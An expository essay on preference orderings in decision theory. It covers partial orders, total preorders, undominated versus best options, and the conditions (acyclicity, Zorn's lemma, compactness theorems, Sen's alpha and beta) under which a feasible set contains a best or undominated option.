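# What Kind of Preference Ordering Optimisation Needs: Partial Orders, Total Preorders and the Existence of a Best Option

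## What is being ordered, and what do the terms mean?

In decision theory, to optimise is to pick an available action whose result ranks high on some ordering of results. The ordering expresses the preference of whoever is choosing, such as a person, a firm or a planning program, and it need not involve quantities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that economists had no accurate way to measure pleasure, and so should make only ordinal comparisons, which state whether one thing is better than, worse than or just as good as another. His argument made preference, rather than pleasure, a basic notion of the social sciences.

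Standard models of choice assume that the chooser can compare every pair of results, but people often choose without comparing them all. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing among five objects knows that she prefers one to all the others, so she does not need to rank the remaining four. How much comparison optimisation requires in general is a question for both order theory and decision theory, and the answer depends on distinctions that words like "best" and "optimal" tend to blur.

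### Actions, results and the preference between them

A simple choice problem has three parts: a set of actions, a function $f$ that maps each action to a value of a target variable, and a preference over those values. The target variable is the outcome the chooser cares about, such as profit, travel time or the whole resulting state of the world. The term "feasible set" can refer either to the actions open to the chooser on a given occasion or to the results those actions can produce.

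A practical reason to order results rather than actions is that an ordering of actions has to be redone for each new purpose. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. If she orders the results, her preference between the materials follows from what she can do with each.

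Much depends on how finely the target variable describes results. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, a paper on automated planning, Wellman and Doyle (1991) require the set of outcomes to distinguish every consequence that the agent cares about and that its actions might affect. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. A variable with only two values, "has bananas" and "has no bananas", leaves out how long the monkey took, how good the bananas are and whether it slipped on a peel, so a planner that considers only this variable may choose badly. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argued that preferences can also depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. Such preferences fit the model only if the description of a result includes the choice that led to it. The variable's values should also be mutually exclusive, because a preference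 for having a dog over having a cat is ambiguous if one could have both.

A preference over values carries back to actions by a simple rule. Write $x \succsim y$ for "$x$ is at least as good as $y$". Then, for any two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$a \succsim b \quad \text{exactly when} \quad f(a) \succsim f(b).$$

Wellman and Doyle rank plans in this way for deterministic environments, where the situation and the plan together fix the outcome. (When results are uncertain, a plan leads only to a probability distribution over outcomes, and the preference has to cover those distributions as well.)

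### Ties, missing comparisons and four kinds of ordering

The theory needs to take only weak preference, $\succsim$ ("at least as good as"), as given, and the other relations are defined by comparing a pair of options in both directions. If $x$ is at least as good as $y$ but $y$ is not at least as good as $x$, the chooser strictly prefers $x$, or $x$ beats $y$. If each is at least as good as the other, they tie. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2002), in *Maximal-Element Rationalizability*, call these three parts of any relation its asymmetric, symmetric and non-comparable factors. A tie is a judgement that two options are equally good, whereas no such judgement is made about an incomparable pair, as when a person cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids in Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

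A preorder is a weak preference that is reflexive and transitive. Reflexive means that every option is at least as good as itself. Transitive means that if $x$ is at least as good as $y$ and $y$ is at least as good as $z$, then $x$ is at least as good as $z$. The other kinds of ordering are preorders with further restrictions.

| Kind of ordering | Can distinct items tie? | Can items be incomparable? |
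|---|---|---|
| Preorder | yes | yes |
| Partial order | no | yes |
| Total preorder | yes | no |
| Total order | no | no |

A "yes" in the table means allowed, not required, so a total order is also a partial order, a total preorder and a preorder. A preference with no incomparable pairs is complete. The names vary widely between authors. Some write "quasi-order" for a preorder and "weak ordering" for a total preorder. Bossert and colleagues use "ordering" on its own only for a total preorder, whereas here it covers all four kinds.

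Two actions can tie even if no two values do, because different actions may have the same result. For example, two routes to the office may both take twenty minutes. *draft inferring minimizers*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, mentions the ordering of the integers by absolute value. No two different distances from zero tie, but 3 and −3 do, since both lie at distance 3. Ranking actions by the values they lead to preserves the reflexivity, transitivity and completeness of a preference over values, but not its ban on ties. A partial order on values therefore gives, in general, only a preorder on actions.

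One could keep a partial order on the actions by recording only which action beats which. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) describes this construction next to the preorder and points out that the two differ in general. Under the partial order, two actions with identical results look incomparable. This doesn't change which actions are unbeaten, because the strict preferences are the same either way, but it can change which actions count as at least as good as all the others. If two actions share the top result, both qualify under the preorder, but neither qualifies under the partial order because it doesn't record the tie.

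A cleaner way to remove ties is to group tied items together and order the groups. *Algorithms for Approximating Conditionally Optimal Bounds* (2025) uses this in a proof, because every preorder is a partial order over its classes of tied items. Turning a preorder into a partial order is therefore mostly routine, but grouping cannot make an incomplete preference complete, because it adds no comparisons that the chooser has not made.

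### Three plans and two scores

Incomparable pairs arise easily when a chooser cares about more than one thing. Suppose that a delivery company scores three plans on speed and safety, in that order, with higher numbers better:

- A = (3, 1)
- A− = (2, 1)
- B = (1, 3)

The company has not decided how much safety a point of speed is worth. It can still use the Pareto order, or product order, under which one plan beats another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. For any number of scores, $x$ beats $y$ when $x_i \ge y_i$ for every $i$ and $x_j > y_j$ for some $j$. (Emmerich and Deutz state the rule for minimisation, so their inequalities are reversed and their "minimal" options are the ones that nothing beats.) This is a partial order on the scores because two plans are each at least as good as the other only if their scores are identical.

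A is better than A− because it is faster and equally safe. B is incomparable with both A and A−, because each is faster than B but less safe.

An option is undominated, or maximal, if no option in the feasible set beats it. It is best, or greatest, if it is at least as good as every option in the feasible set. In symbols, following Bossert and colleagues, the undominated and the best options in a set $S$ are

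$$M(S) = \{x \in S : \text{no } y \in S \text{ beats } x\},$$
$$G(S) = \{x \in S : x \succsim y \text{ for every } y \in S\}.$$

Among the three plans, A and B are undominated. No plan is best, because neither A nor B is at least as good as the other, and A− is worse than A.

A best option is always undominated, since no option is better than one that is at least as good as everything. The converse needs completeness. Suppose no option is better than $x$. If $x$ and $y$ are comparable, then $x$ is either better than $y$ or tied with it, so $x$ is at least as good as $y$. Under a total preorder, "undominated" and "best" therefore pick out the same options, and authors who assume completeness can use the words interchangeably. Under an incomplete preference, they can't, because an undominated option may not be comparable to every other option and so may not be best.

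Sen cared about the weaker notion because people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging the options. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of lecture slides on Sen's view, uses three options with the same structure as the plans above: saving a human life, winning a sum of money, and winning another sum that the chooser likes better. The chooser ranks the two sums but finds each incommensurable with the life, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. None of the three options is therefore best, but a chooser who only needs an option that no other beats can take either the life or the preferred sum.

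The same structure shows that incomparability differs from a tie. If B tied with both A and A−, transitivity would force A and A− to tie with each other, but A is better because it scores one point higher on speed. Adding that point to A− still leaves it incomparable with B.

Whether a plan is best or undominated depends on the feasible set. If B were removed, A would be best. If A were removed instead, A− would become undominated, although nothing about it would have changed. If a plan scoring (3, 3) were added, it would be best and the only undominated plan. Both terms also depend on the ordering. If the company counts one plan as beating another only when it is better on every score, A− is undominated, because A is no safer. Emmerich and Deutz call such an option weakly efficient.

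Wellman and Doyle derive a similar ordering without scores, from a list of goals that each outcome either satisfies or fails. One outcome is at least as good as another if it satisfies every goal that the other satisfies and the two agree in all respects that the goals do not cover. A plan that meets only the deadline is then incomparable with a plan that meets only the budget, so the goals alone do not always determine which plan to choose. In their account, the agent's underlying preference is complete, and the goals specify only part of it. Two options can therefore be incomparable in a model either because the person's preference is incomplete or because the model describes it incompletely.

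### What "locally best" can mean

Here, an option is called undominated, or best, relative to the feasible set, which is the set of actions open to the chooser. This is the sense that matters for A and B, rather than being "locally" best. A plan that would score (4, 4) does not count against A if nobody can carry it out.

The phrase could also mean best within a group of options that are all comparable with one another, which order theorists call a chain. A and A− form a chain in which A is best, and B is a chain by itself. An option is undominated, the previous sense of the phrase, exactly when it is best in every chain of feasible options that contains it. An undominated option is comparable with every other member of its chains and none of them beats it, so it is best in each. A dominated option is not best in the chain it forms with the option that beats it, though it may be best in others.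 For example, A− is best in the chain it forms with a slower plan scoring (1, 1), but A still beats it.

In the literature on search algorithms, a local optimum is an option that no nearby option beats. Nearness depends on which changes the search can make in one step, not on the preference. Suppose that the five settings of a dial score 1, 4, 2, 3 and 7 from left to right, and that a search starts at the left end and moves to a neighbouring setting only if the score goes up. It stops at the setting that scores 4, although the setting that scores 7 is feasible. Every pair of scores is comparable, so the search doesn't miss the best setting because of incompleteness.

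### Choosing from the top and moving up

So far, "optimise" has meant choosing an option from the top of an ordering. It can also mean moving up an ordering, which doesn't require anyone to choose. The LessWrong post *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* starts from a set of world states, a total ordering of them, and an update function that takes each state to the next. It defines optimisation as a process in which states reliably go to states higher in the ordering.

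The two meanings may call for different structure. Choosing from the top requires that a top exist, which is not true of some feasible sets, but it does not matter how the lower options compare with one another. Moving up requires the ordering to compare the states a process passes through, but it does not require a top. For example, a counter that adds one at every step climbs through the integers for ever. If each state is at least as good as the one before, transitivity makes every pair of visited states comparable, whatever gaps the ordering has elsewhere. The delivery company moves up if it switches from A− to A, but the Pareto order does not class a switch from A− to B as progress, decline or standing still. A total ordering rules out such cases, but a process that never encounters one does not need a total ordering.

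An ordering alone does not give amounts in either setting. *introduction to optimization*, another LessWrong draft, accepts that a formalism restricted to orderings defines whether one state is better or worse than another, but not how bad a state is. This doesn't matter when choosing among the three plans, since A beats A− however small the gap in speed, but it matters more for processes. *Order-theoretic optimization* notes that it is easy to tell whether a trajectory is going up, but that comparing how strongly two trajectories optimise would typically require adding something to the ordering, such as a probability measure or a utility function, which assigns a number to each state.

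## When does every feasible set contain an undominated or a best option?

The company can check its three delivery plans for an undominated or a best one, but a theory of choice also has to cover sets that have not come up yet. The set of goods a shopper can afford changes whenever a price or her income changes, and an economist who models her wants to know that she can always choose something. Quartieri (2021), in *Existence of maximals via right traces*, takes this concern from the economist Mark Walker, who pointed out in 1977 that economists usually care whether each set in a whole family has an undominated option.

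The answer depends on both the preference and the family. The simplest family to start with is that of all non-empty finite sets.

### Finite sets

Transitivity is not needed here, so let $\succsim$ be any weak preference, whether or not it is a preorder, with strict preference, ties and incomparability defined as before. Strict preference is acyclic if no chain of strict preferences leads back to its start. Every non-empty finite set has an undominated option exactly when strict preference is acyclic.

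To prove this, suppose first that strict preference is acyclic, and take a set of $n$ options. A walk starts at any option in the set and keeps moving to one that beats the current option until there is none. It cannot return to an option it has left, because the moves in between would form a cycle. It therefore stops after at most $n-1$ moves, at an option that nothing in the set beats.

Now suppose there is a cycle in which $x_1$ beats $x_2$, $x_2$ beats $x_3$, and so on until $x_k$ beats $x_1$. The finite set $\{x_1, \dots, x_k\}$ then has no undominated member, because each member is beaten by another.

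Kukushkin (2005), in *On the existence of maximal elements*, treats this equivalence as well known. Lescanne (2009), in *Feasibility/Desirability Games for Normal Form Games, Choice Models and Evolutionary Games*, puts the first half in terms of a graph with an arrow from each option to every option that beats it. If the graph is finite and has no cycles, it has a sink, which is an option that no arrow leaves. Where a walk along the arrows ends can depend on where it starts. Among the delivery plans, a walk from A− moves to A and stops, while a walk from B stops at once.

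The condition for best options is stronger. Every non-empty finite set has a best option exactly when preference is complete and strict preference is acyclic. These conditions are sufficient because acyclicity guarantees an undominated option, and under a complete preference an undominated option is best. Completeness is necessary because a best option in any pair $\{x, y\}$ is at least as good as the other, which makes $x$ and $y$ comparable, and one-element sets force each option to be at least as good as itself. Acyclicity is necessary because the members of a cycle form a set with no undominated option, and a best option is always undominated.

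Neither proof used transitivity. Suppose $a$ ties with $b$ and $b$ ties with $c$, but the chooser prefers $a$ to $c$. Then "at least as good as" is not transitive, since $c$ is at least as good as $b$ and $b$ is at least as good as $a$, but $c$ is not at least as good as $a$. Still, every set of these options has a best member. In $\{a, b, c\}$ both $a$ and $b$ are best, in $\{b, c\}$ both $b$ and $c$ are, and in $\{a, c\}$ only $a$ is.

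Such preferences are plausible. In *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, Border (2012) says he may be indifferent between $n$ and $n+1$ micrograms of sugar in his coffee for every $n$, but not between one microgram and ten million. Whether someone with such preferences can choose from every set is a separate question from whether her choices are consistent across sets.

Transitivity of strict preference does guarantee that every dominated option in a finite set is beaten by an undominated one. Without transitivity, this can fail. Suppose that $z$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $x$, but $z$ and $x$ are incomparable. Only $z$ is undominated in $\{x, y, z\}$, and it does not beat $x$. Someone who holds $x$ knows that she can do better, but cannot point to an undominated option that is better than $x$. If strict preference is transitive, moving repeatedly from a dominated option to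 a better one ends at an undominated option that beats the starting point. Kukushkin (2023), in *Maximizing a preference relation on complete chains and lattices*, calls this guarantee the NM-property. On finite sets it holds exactly when strict preference is transitive.

Acyclicity alone is a weak condition. A person who cannot compare any two options satisfies it, because she has no strict preferences and so no cycles. Nishimura and Ok (2022) discuss such a person, with four options, in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*. Every option is undominated in every set she faces, as it is for someone who is indifferent among all four. An undominated option may therefore exist only because the chooser has few strict preferences.

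### Which sets can become feasible?

Both equivalences concern all non-empty finite sets. For a smaller family, part of each argument can fail.

Suppose that among four options, $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, $c$ beats $a$, and $d$ beats all three. In the full set, $d$ is best despite the cycle. If $d$ becomes unavailable, no undominated option remains. Someone who knows that $d$ will always be available can therefore always choose a best option, but someone who might lose $d$ cannot count on having even an undominated one.

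Border gives an example in which choices form a cycle but every feasible set still has a best option. The only feasible sets are the three pairs that can be formed from $x$, $y$ and $z$. The chooser takes $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$, so each pair has a best option. The set of all three would have no best option, but it is not feasible.

So acyclicity is sufficient for any family of finite sets, but it is necessary only if the members of each possible cycle can form a feasible set on their own. Completeness is necessary for best options only if every pair of options can be the whole feasible set. For example, the delivery company does not have to compare A with B if the plan scoring (3, 3) is always available.

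Game theory has a less artificial case. In a strategic game each player picks a strategy, and a strategy profile lists everyone's picks. Here one profile beats another if some player prefers it and can reach it from the other by changing only her own strategy. An undominated profile is then a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. Lescanne's examples include matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Whoever is losing can turn her coin over and win, so each of the four profiles is beaten by the next in a cycle, and none is an equilibrium.

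If this relation between profiles is acyclic, a finite game has an equilibrium, and it still has one after players lose some of their strategies. The converse is false, since Kukushkin's 2005 paper cites a result of Takahashi and Yamamori (2002) that a game can have an equilibrium under every restriction of the players' strategies and still contain a cycle. This is possible because restricting each player's strategies separately does not produce every set of profiles, so the profiles in the cycle may never form the feasible set on their own. Kukushkin shows that the two conditions are equivalent if any profile may prove unacceptable to all players, because the acceptable profiles can then form any set.

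### Endless ascents

A preference over infinitely many options can be a total order (transitive, complete and free of ties) and still have no best option. The integers in their usual order have no largest member, because for any integer $n$, $n+1$ is larger. The open interval $(0,1)$, the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, has none either, because for any $x$ in it, the number halfway between $x$ and 1 is larger. The argument for finite sets fails here because we can keep moving to a better option forever without returning to an earlier one.

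The philosopher John Pollock described a choice with this structure. An immortal person owns a bottle of wine that improves every day for ever. She can open it on any day or never open it, which is the worst option. Opening it on any given day is worse than opening it the next day. If she waits whenever the wine will be better tomorrow, she never drinks it.

One way to exclude such cases is to ban infinite ascents, which are sequences $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ in which each term beats the one before. As Kukushkin notes in the 2023 paper, every non-empty set, finite or infinite, has an undominated option exactly when there are no infinite ascents. The terms of an infinite ascent form a set with no undominated option, since each term loses to the next. Conversely, if a non-empty set has no undominated option, one can start anywhere in it and keep moving to something better, which produces an infinite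 ascent. The ban also rules out cycles, since going round a cycle for ever is an infinite ascent with repeated terms. If preference is also complete, every non-empty set has a best option.

Some natural preferences pass this test. A manufacturer who wants as few defects as possible can improve on 40 defects at most 40 times, so every set of defect counts has a best member even though there are infinitely many counts. But banning infinite ascents excludes more than necessary. The interval $[0,1]$ contains the infinite ascent 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, yet it has a best member, 1. The ascent prevents a set from having a best member only if the set contains nothing above it.

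Zorn's lemma, a standard theorem of set theory, guarantees that a non-empty partially ordered set has an undominated option if every chain in the set has an upper bound in the set. A chain is a group of mutually comparable options, and an upper bound of a chain is an option at least as good as every member of it. The set can therefore contain infinite ascents, provided that each has an upper bound in the set. The lemma extends to preorders if equally good options are grouped and treated as one.

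The proof continues the walk past infinitely many steps. The walk starts at any option and keeps moving to a better one. Whenever it has made infinitely many moves without ending, it jumps to an upper bound of all the options visited so far and continues from there. If no option were undominated, the walk would never repeat itself and could run for more steps than the set has members, which is impossible. Transfinite recursion, a method for defining processes that continue beyond infinitely many steps, makes this rigorous. The argument proves that an undominated option exists but does not give a practical way to find it.

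The lemma doesn't help with a total preorder, because the whole set is then a chain and any upper bound of it is a best option, so checking the lemma's condition already involves finding a best option. The lemma is useful when preferences are incomplete, but even then its condition is sufficient, not necessary, for an undominated option to exist. Suppose that the owner of the wine could also give the bottle to a friend, and that she cannot compare this with drinking it on any day or with leaving it unopened. Giving it away is undominated, although the days still form a chain with no upper bound. But giving it away is not better than drinking it on day 5, and every option that is better than day 5 is itself dominated, so the NM-property fails.

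### Compact sets

Most existence theorems in economics rely on a notion of which options are close to one another. A set of points on a line or in a plane is compact if it is bounded and contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The interval $[0,1]$ is compact, but $(0,1)$ is not, because it excludes 1, the limit of the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The integers are not compact because they are unbounded.

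The general definition of compactness uses open sets. A set is open if, for each of its points, it contains all points close enough to that one. A set $K$ is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers $K$, finitely many of them cover it. This definition matters here because it reduces a question about infinitely many options to one about finitely many.

Let $L(x)$ be the set of options that $x$ beats. If strict preference is acyclic and every $L(x)$ is open, then every non-empty compact set has an undominated option. Bergstrom published a proof in *Maximal elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets* (1975), and Walker published a version in 1977. Openness means that any option that beats $z$ also beats everything close enough to $z$, so a small move away from $z$ cannot make quality jump upwards.

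To prove the theorem, suppose that a non-empty compact set $K$ has no undominated option. Then for each $z$ in $K$, some $x$ in $K$ beats $z$, so the sets $L(x)$ for $x$ in $K$ cover $K$. Since $K$ is compact and these sets are open, finitely many of them, $L(x_1), \dots, L(x_n)$, also cover $K$. By the finite result, acyclicity ensures that some $x_i$ is undominated within $\{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$. But $x_i$ is in $K$, so it lies in some $L(x_j)$ with $1 \le j \le n$. Then $x_j$ beats $x_i$, which contradicts the choice of $x_i$.

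Without openness, a compact set can lack a best option, even under a total order. Quartieri adapts an example from Tian and Zhou in which the options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Every rational number ranks above every irrational one, and within each group larger numbers rank above smaller ones. The best option in the whole interval is 1. But the compact set of numbers from 0 to $e/3$, which is about 0.906 and irrational, has no best option because it contains no largest rational number.

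Pollock's wine fails for the same reason. Treating "never" as the limit of later and later days makes the set of options compact. Each day is better than the one before, but "never" is the worst option. Day 5 therefore beats "never" but does not beat any of the days after it, however late, so $L(\text{day } 5)$ is not open.

But openness is not necessary, and it excludes some standard preferences. Suppose the delivery company's scores can take any value, so that plans are points in a plane. Under the Pareto order, plan A = (3, 1) beats (2, 1) but does not beat (2, 1.001), or any other plan that is even slightly safer than A. $L(A)$ is therefore not open, and the theorem does not apply.

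An older result does. Quartieri traces it to Wallace, who proved a version in a 1945 article on fixed points. It requires a preorder, and in place of open sets $L(x)$ it requires the set $U(x)$ of options at least as good as $x$ to be closed, meaning that it contains all its limits. The plans that score at least 3 on speed and at least 1 on safety form a closed set, and the same holds for every other plan. Every compact set of plans therefore has an undominated member under the Pareto order. (One can also see this directly. A plan with the highest sum of scores is undominated, because any plan that beat it would have a higher sum.)

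If preference is complete, the two conditions coincide, because $x$ beats exactly the options outside $U(x)$, and a set is open exactly when its complement is closed. For incomplete preferences the conditions are not equivalent, but Quartieri shows that Wallace's argument underlies both theorems. The method is to rank options by what lies above them. An option $y$ is above $x$ if a chain of strict preferences leads up from $x$ to $y$, and $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$ if everything above $y$ is also above $x$. This new ranking is reflexive and transitive even if the original preference is not transitive. When the sets $L(x)$ are open, the new ranking satisfies Wallace's condition and so has an undominated option. If the original preference is acyclic, it therefore has an undominated option too.

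A similar argument shows that a best option exists under a condition weaker than completeness. Bueno, Cotrina and García (2023) observe in *Existence and uniqueness of maximal elements for preference relations* that the best options in $K$ are those that belong to $U(x)$ for every $x$ in $K$. If $K$ is compact and each $U(x)$ is closed, these sets all share a member of $K$ as long as every finite collection of them does. For a preorder, it is enough to check pairs. If $K$ contains an option at least as good as both members of any pair, then it also contains one at least as good as that option and a third, and so on through any finite list. Under a preorder with closed sets $U(x)$, a non-empty compact set therefore has a best option exactly when, for every two of its members, it contains an option at least as good as both.

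Without transitivity, a set may have no best option even if every pair of options in it does. Bueno and colleagues construct a complete preference on $[0,1]$ in which 1/2 beats 0, 0 beats 1 and 1 beats 1/2. No option in the interval is at least as good as all three.

### Settling for nearly best

The owner of the ever-better wine might settle for a day that is nearly as good as any other. This is often sensible, but it requires a measure of how much better one day is than another, which an ordering does not provide.

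Suppose the quality of the wine on day $n$ is $1 - 1/n$. Quality never reaches 1, but it is 0.99 on day 100, so waiting longer can add at most 0.01. If quality is instead $n/(n+100)$, it is 0.5 on day 100, and waiting could almost double it. If quality is $n$, there is no limit to how much waiting can add, so no day is nearly best. All three scales rank the days in the same order, so we can't tell from the order alone whether day 100 is nearly best.

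Defining "nearly best" by counting options instead of measuring quality makes matters worse. Each day beats only "never" and the finitely many days before it, while infinitely many later days beat it, so every day ranks near the bottom by this count.

Even with a suitable scale, the owner has to choose a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the first scale, she can drink the wine on day 100, but with a tolerance of 0.001 she has to wait until day 1,000, when the wine is better. If she cares only about quality, every tolerance she might pick is worse than a smaller one, so she has the original problem again.

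She escapes it if differences below some size do not matter to her. If one day beats another only when its quality is more than 0.01 higher, and the two otherwise tie, then every day from day 100 onwards is best on the first scale. She cannot keep moving to a better day forever, because each step gains more than 0.01 and quality never exceeds 1. However, ties are no longer transitive. Day 50 ties with day 100 and day 100 ties with day 200, but day 200 beats day 50 by 0.015. Her preference is complete and acyclic, like the one in Border's sugar example. On the third scale, the tolerance does not help, because quality grows without limit and some later day is always better by more than 0.01.

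Another reply is that nobody lives for ever and real choices are finite. If the bottle lasts $N$ days, the best day to open it is day $N$. This solves the problem for anyone who knows $N$, but it doesn't solve the infinite version, because as $N$ grows the best day moves later without limit, and in the limit the bottle is never opened.

For the wine, the trouble with taking limits comes from the upward jump between "never" and the days. With incomplete preferences, the same trouble can arise without a jump. In an example from *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020), Ann buys quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$ of two goods. She counts one bundle as at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on both $q_1 + q_2$ and $q_1 + 2q_2$. She has 1 to spend, the first good costs 1 and the second costs $1 + 1/n$. The bundle (1, 0), which spends everything on the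 first good, is undominated for every $n$, because moving any money to the second good lowers $q_1 + q_2$. As $n$ grows, the price of the second good falls towards 1. At a price of exactly 1, she can afford (0, 1), which dominates (1, 0) because it matches it on the first score and beats it on the second.

An undominated bundle exists at every price, including the limit price, but (1, 0) becomes dominated at the limit. Someone with an incomplete preference who solves closer and closer approximations to her problem may therefore end up with a dominated option. Berge's maximum theorem rules this out when a continuous utility function represents the preference and the compact feasible sets change continuously.

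### Which preferences have a top in every compact set?

The theorems of Wallace, Bergstrom and Walker give sufficient conditions. In the finite case, acyclicity is both necessary and sufficient. It would be useful to have an equally simple necessary and sufficient condition for every non-empty compact set to contain an undominated option.

For total preorders, at least where distances between options are defined, Smith found in 1974 a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for every compact set to contain a best option. Whenever each term of a convergent sequence beats the one before, the limit must beat every term. The condition is necessary because the terms and the limit together form a compact set, and no term can be best, since the next one beats it, so the limit must be. The condition fails in the wine example and the example with the rationals, where the limit of an ascending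 sequence is worse than its terms.

Every non-empty compact set can have a best member even under some preferences that the earlier theorems don't cover. Suppose the delivery company ranks plans by speed and uses safety only to break ties. Under this lexicographic order, the sets $L(x)$ are not open and the sets $U(x)$ are not closed. Every non-empty compact set of plans still has a best member, which is the safest of the fastest plans.

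Kukushkin (2008), in *Maximizing an interval order on compact subsets of its domain*, extended the characterisation to interval orders, in which each option has a range of values and beats another only if its whole range lies higher. Such preferences arise when estimates have margins of error. For interval orders, two conditions are enough: strict preference is acyclic, and no term of a convergent ascent beats the limit, even if the limit does not beat the terms.

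Kukushkin (2023) repeats an example that shows the difference. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and larger numbers beat smaller ones, except that 1 is incomparable with every other number. Every non-empty compact set has an undominated option, because it either contains 1 or has a largest member below 1. In the whole interval, though, only 1 is undominated, and it does not beat any other number. Smith's stronger condition on limits guarantees the NM-property on every compact set.

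Kukushkin proved in 2005 that no comparably simple condition exists for preferences in general. He considered conditions that allow or forbid configurations. A configuration lists points and specifies which beat which and which sequences converge. Transitivity, acyclicity and the previously published sufficient conditions all have this form.

The proof uses a circle on which each point loses to exactly one other, the point one radian further round. Because $2\pi$ is irrational, repeated steps of one radian never return to the start, so there is no cycle. The circle is compact, but it has no undominated point. If a single point $p$ is removed, every non-empty compact subset of what remains has an undominated point. Otherwise, one could start at a point in the subset and keep stepping round without leaving it. These steps come arbitrarily close to every point of the circle, and a compact subset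 contains its limits, so the subset would have to contain $p$.

The circle therefore lacks the property but gains it when $p$ is removed. Yet any configuration that occurs in the circle also occurs in the circle without $p$, so configurations cannot be used to distinguish the two. This is because a configuration involves at most countably many points, so we can always rotate it until none of them falls on $p$, and rotation preserves which points beat which and which sequences converge.

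This does not rule out more complicated conditions. Kukushkin says one can write down such a condition if its logical form is unrestricted, but that it would have no practical use. Quartieri's 2021 paper has a necessary and sufficient condition for arbitrary relations, based on a modified version of the ranking of options by what lies above them.

Quartieri (2022), in *On the Existence of Greatest Elements and Maximizers*, gives a characterisation for total preorders that depends only on the notion of closeness. A total preorder has a best option in every non-empty compact set exactly when one can redefine closeness so that every compact set stays compact and every $U(x)$ becomes closed. This works partly because the new notion of closeness can be derived from the preference itself, so the condition is a less independent check than it may seem. He describes the corresponding question for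 other relations as open.

Kukushkin's impossibility result still holds when restricted to transitive relations. In the circle example, we can say that each point loses to every point that can be reached from it by following the steps. Strict preference is then transitive, and the argument is almost unchanged. So there is no simple condition of this kind for partial orders on compact sets, while total preorders have Smith's condition.

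## What does a total preorder add?

A chooser whose strict preference is acyclic can find an undominated option in any finite set, so she does not need a total preorder for that. A total preorder helps when she chooses more than once or has too many options to examine together. It makes her choices from different sets more consistent with each other, and she can usually represent the whole ordering by giving each option a number. However, it also requires ties to be transitive, which is hard to reconcile with people's limited ability to tell similar options apart.

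### Choices that agree across sets

Let $C(S)$ be the options that a chooser's preference permits her to take from a finite set $S$, even if she takes only one. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, points out that someone who takes a banana when an apple is available shows only that her preference permitted the banana, not that it ruled out the apple. Assume that every non-empty finite set is feasible and that $C(S)$ is never empty.

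Two conditions due to Sen relate the choices from a set $S$ to those from a larger set $T$ that contains it:

- **Alpha:** if $x$ is in $S$ and $x \in C(T)$, then $x \in C(S)$.
- **Beta:** if $x$ and $y$ are both in $C(S)$ and $y \in C(T)$, then $x \in C(T)$.

Sen illustrated alpha and beta with sport. Alpha implies that a world champion from Pakistan is also a champion of Pakistan. Beta implies that if one of Pakistan's joint champions is a world champion, they all are.

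Choosing undominated options always satisfies alpha, because removing options cannot introduce one that beats $x$. But it can violate beta, as the delivery company's plans show. Given only A− = (2, 1) and B = (1, 3), the company may choose either. Once A = (3, 1) is also available, it beats A− but not B, so the company may still choose B but not A−. Bradley discusses a case with this structure and thinks beta ought to fail there. The new option is a reason to reject the one it beats, but has no bearing on an option that nobody has compared with it.

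Under a total preorder this cannot happen. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1959 that choices from all finite sets are the best options under some total preorder exactly when they satisfy a condition equivalent to alpha and beta together. The condition is that if $x$ is ever permitted while $y$ is available and rejected, then $y$ is never permitted when $x$ is available. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, identifies this with the weak axiom of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson had introduced in an earlier form for consumers.

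One half of the proof shows that best options satisfy alpha and beta. They satisfy alpha because an option at least as good as everything in $T$ is also at least as good as everything in its subset $S$. They satisfy beta because any two best options in $S$ are tied, so if one is at least as good as everything in $T$, then by transitivity so is the other.

For the other half, suppose that choices satisfy both conditions, and count $x$ as at least as good as $y$, written $x \succsim y$, when $x \in C(\{x,y\})$. This preference is complete, since every pair has a permitted option. For transitivity, suppose that $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim z$. If $C(\{x,y,z\})$ contains $z$, then by alpha $z$ is permitted in $\{y,z\}$, where $y$ is permitted too, so by beta $y$ is also in $C(\{x,y,z\})$. In the same way, if $C(\{x,y,z\})$ contains $y$, it contains $x$. It contains at least one of the three,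 so it contains $x$, and by alpha $x \in C(\{x,z\})$, which means $x \succsim z$.

We still need to check that $C(S)$ is the set of best options in $S$. If $x \in C(S)$, then by alpha $x$ is at least as good as every other member of $S$. Conversely, suppose $x$ is at least as good as every member of $S$, and let $z$ be any member of $C(S)$. Both $x$ and $z$ are permitted in $\{x,z\}$, and $z$ is in $C(S)$, so by beta $x$ is in $C(S)$ too.

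Apart from $S$ itself, the proof uses only pairs and triples, so the theorem holds for any family of finite sets that includes all pairs and triples. Pairs alone are not enough. In Border's example of three feasible pairs, the choices are cyclic but still satisfy alpha and beta, because neither condition applies unless one feasible set contains another.

Arrow's theorem shows when choices fit a total preorder, but choices can fit one even when the chooser's preferences are incomplete. If $C(S)$ always has exactly one member, beta holds trivially, and alpha alone is enough for the choices to fit a total order. Suppose an observer sees only the plan that the company finally takes, and the company habitually takes the fastest when several plans are undominated. These choices satisfy alpha, and they fit a total order that puts speed first and uses safety to break ties. But the company may have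 no view about whether speed matters more than safety, and may follow the habit only because it has to deliver the parcels somehow. Bradley therefore rejects the usual inference from "she always chooses" to "her preference is complete".

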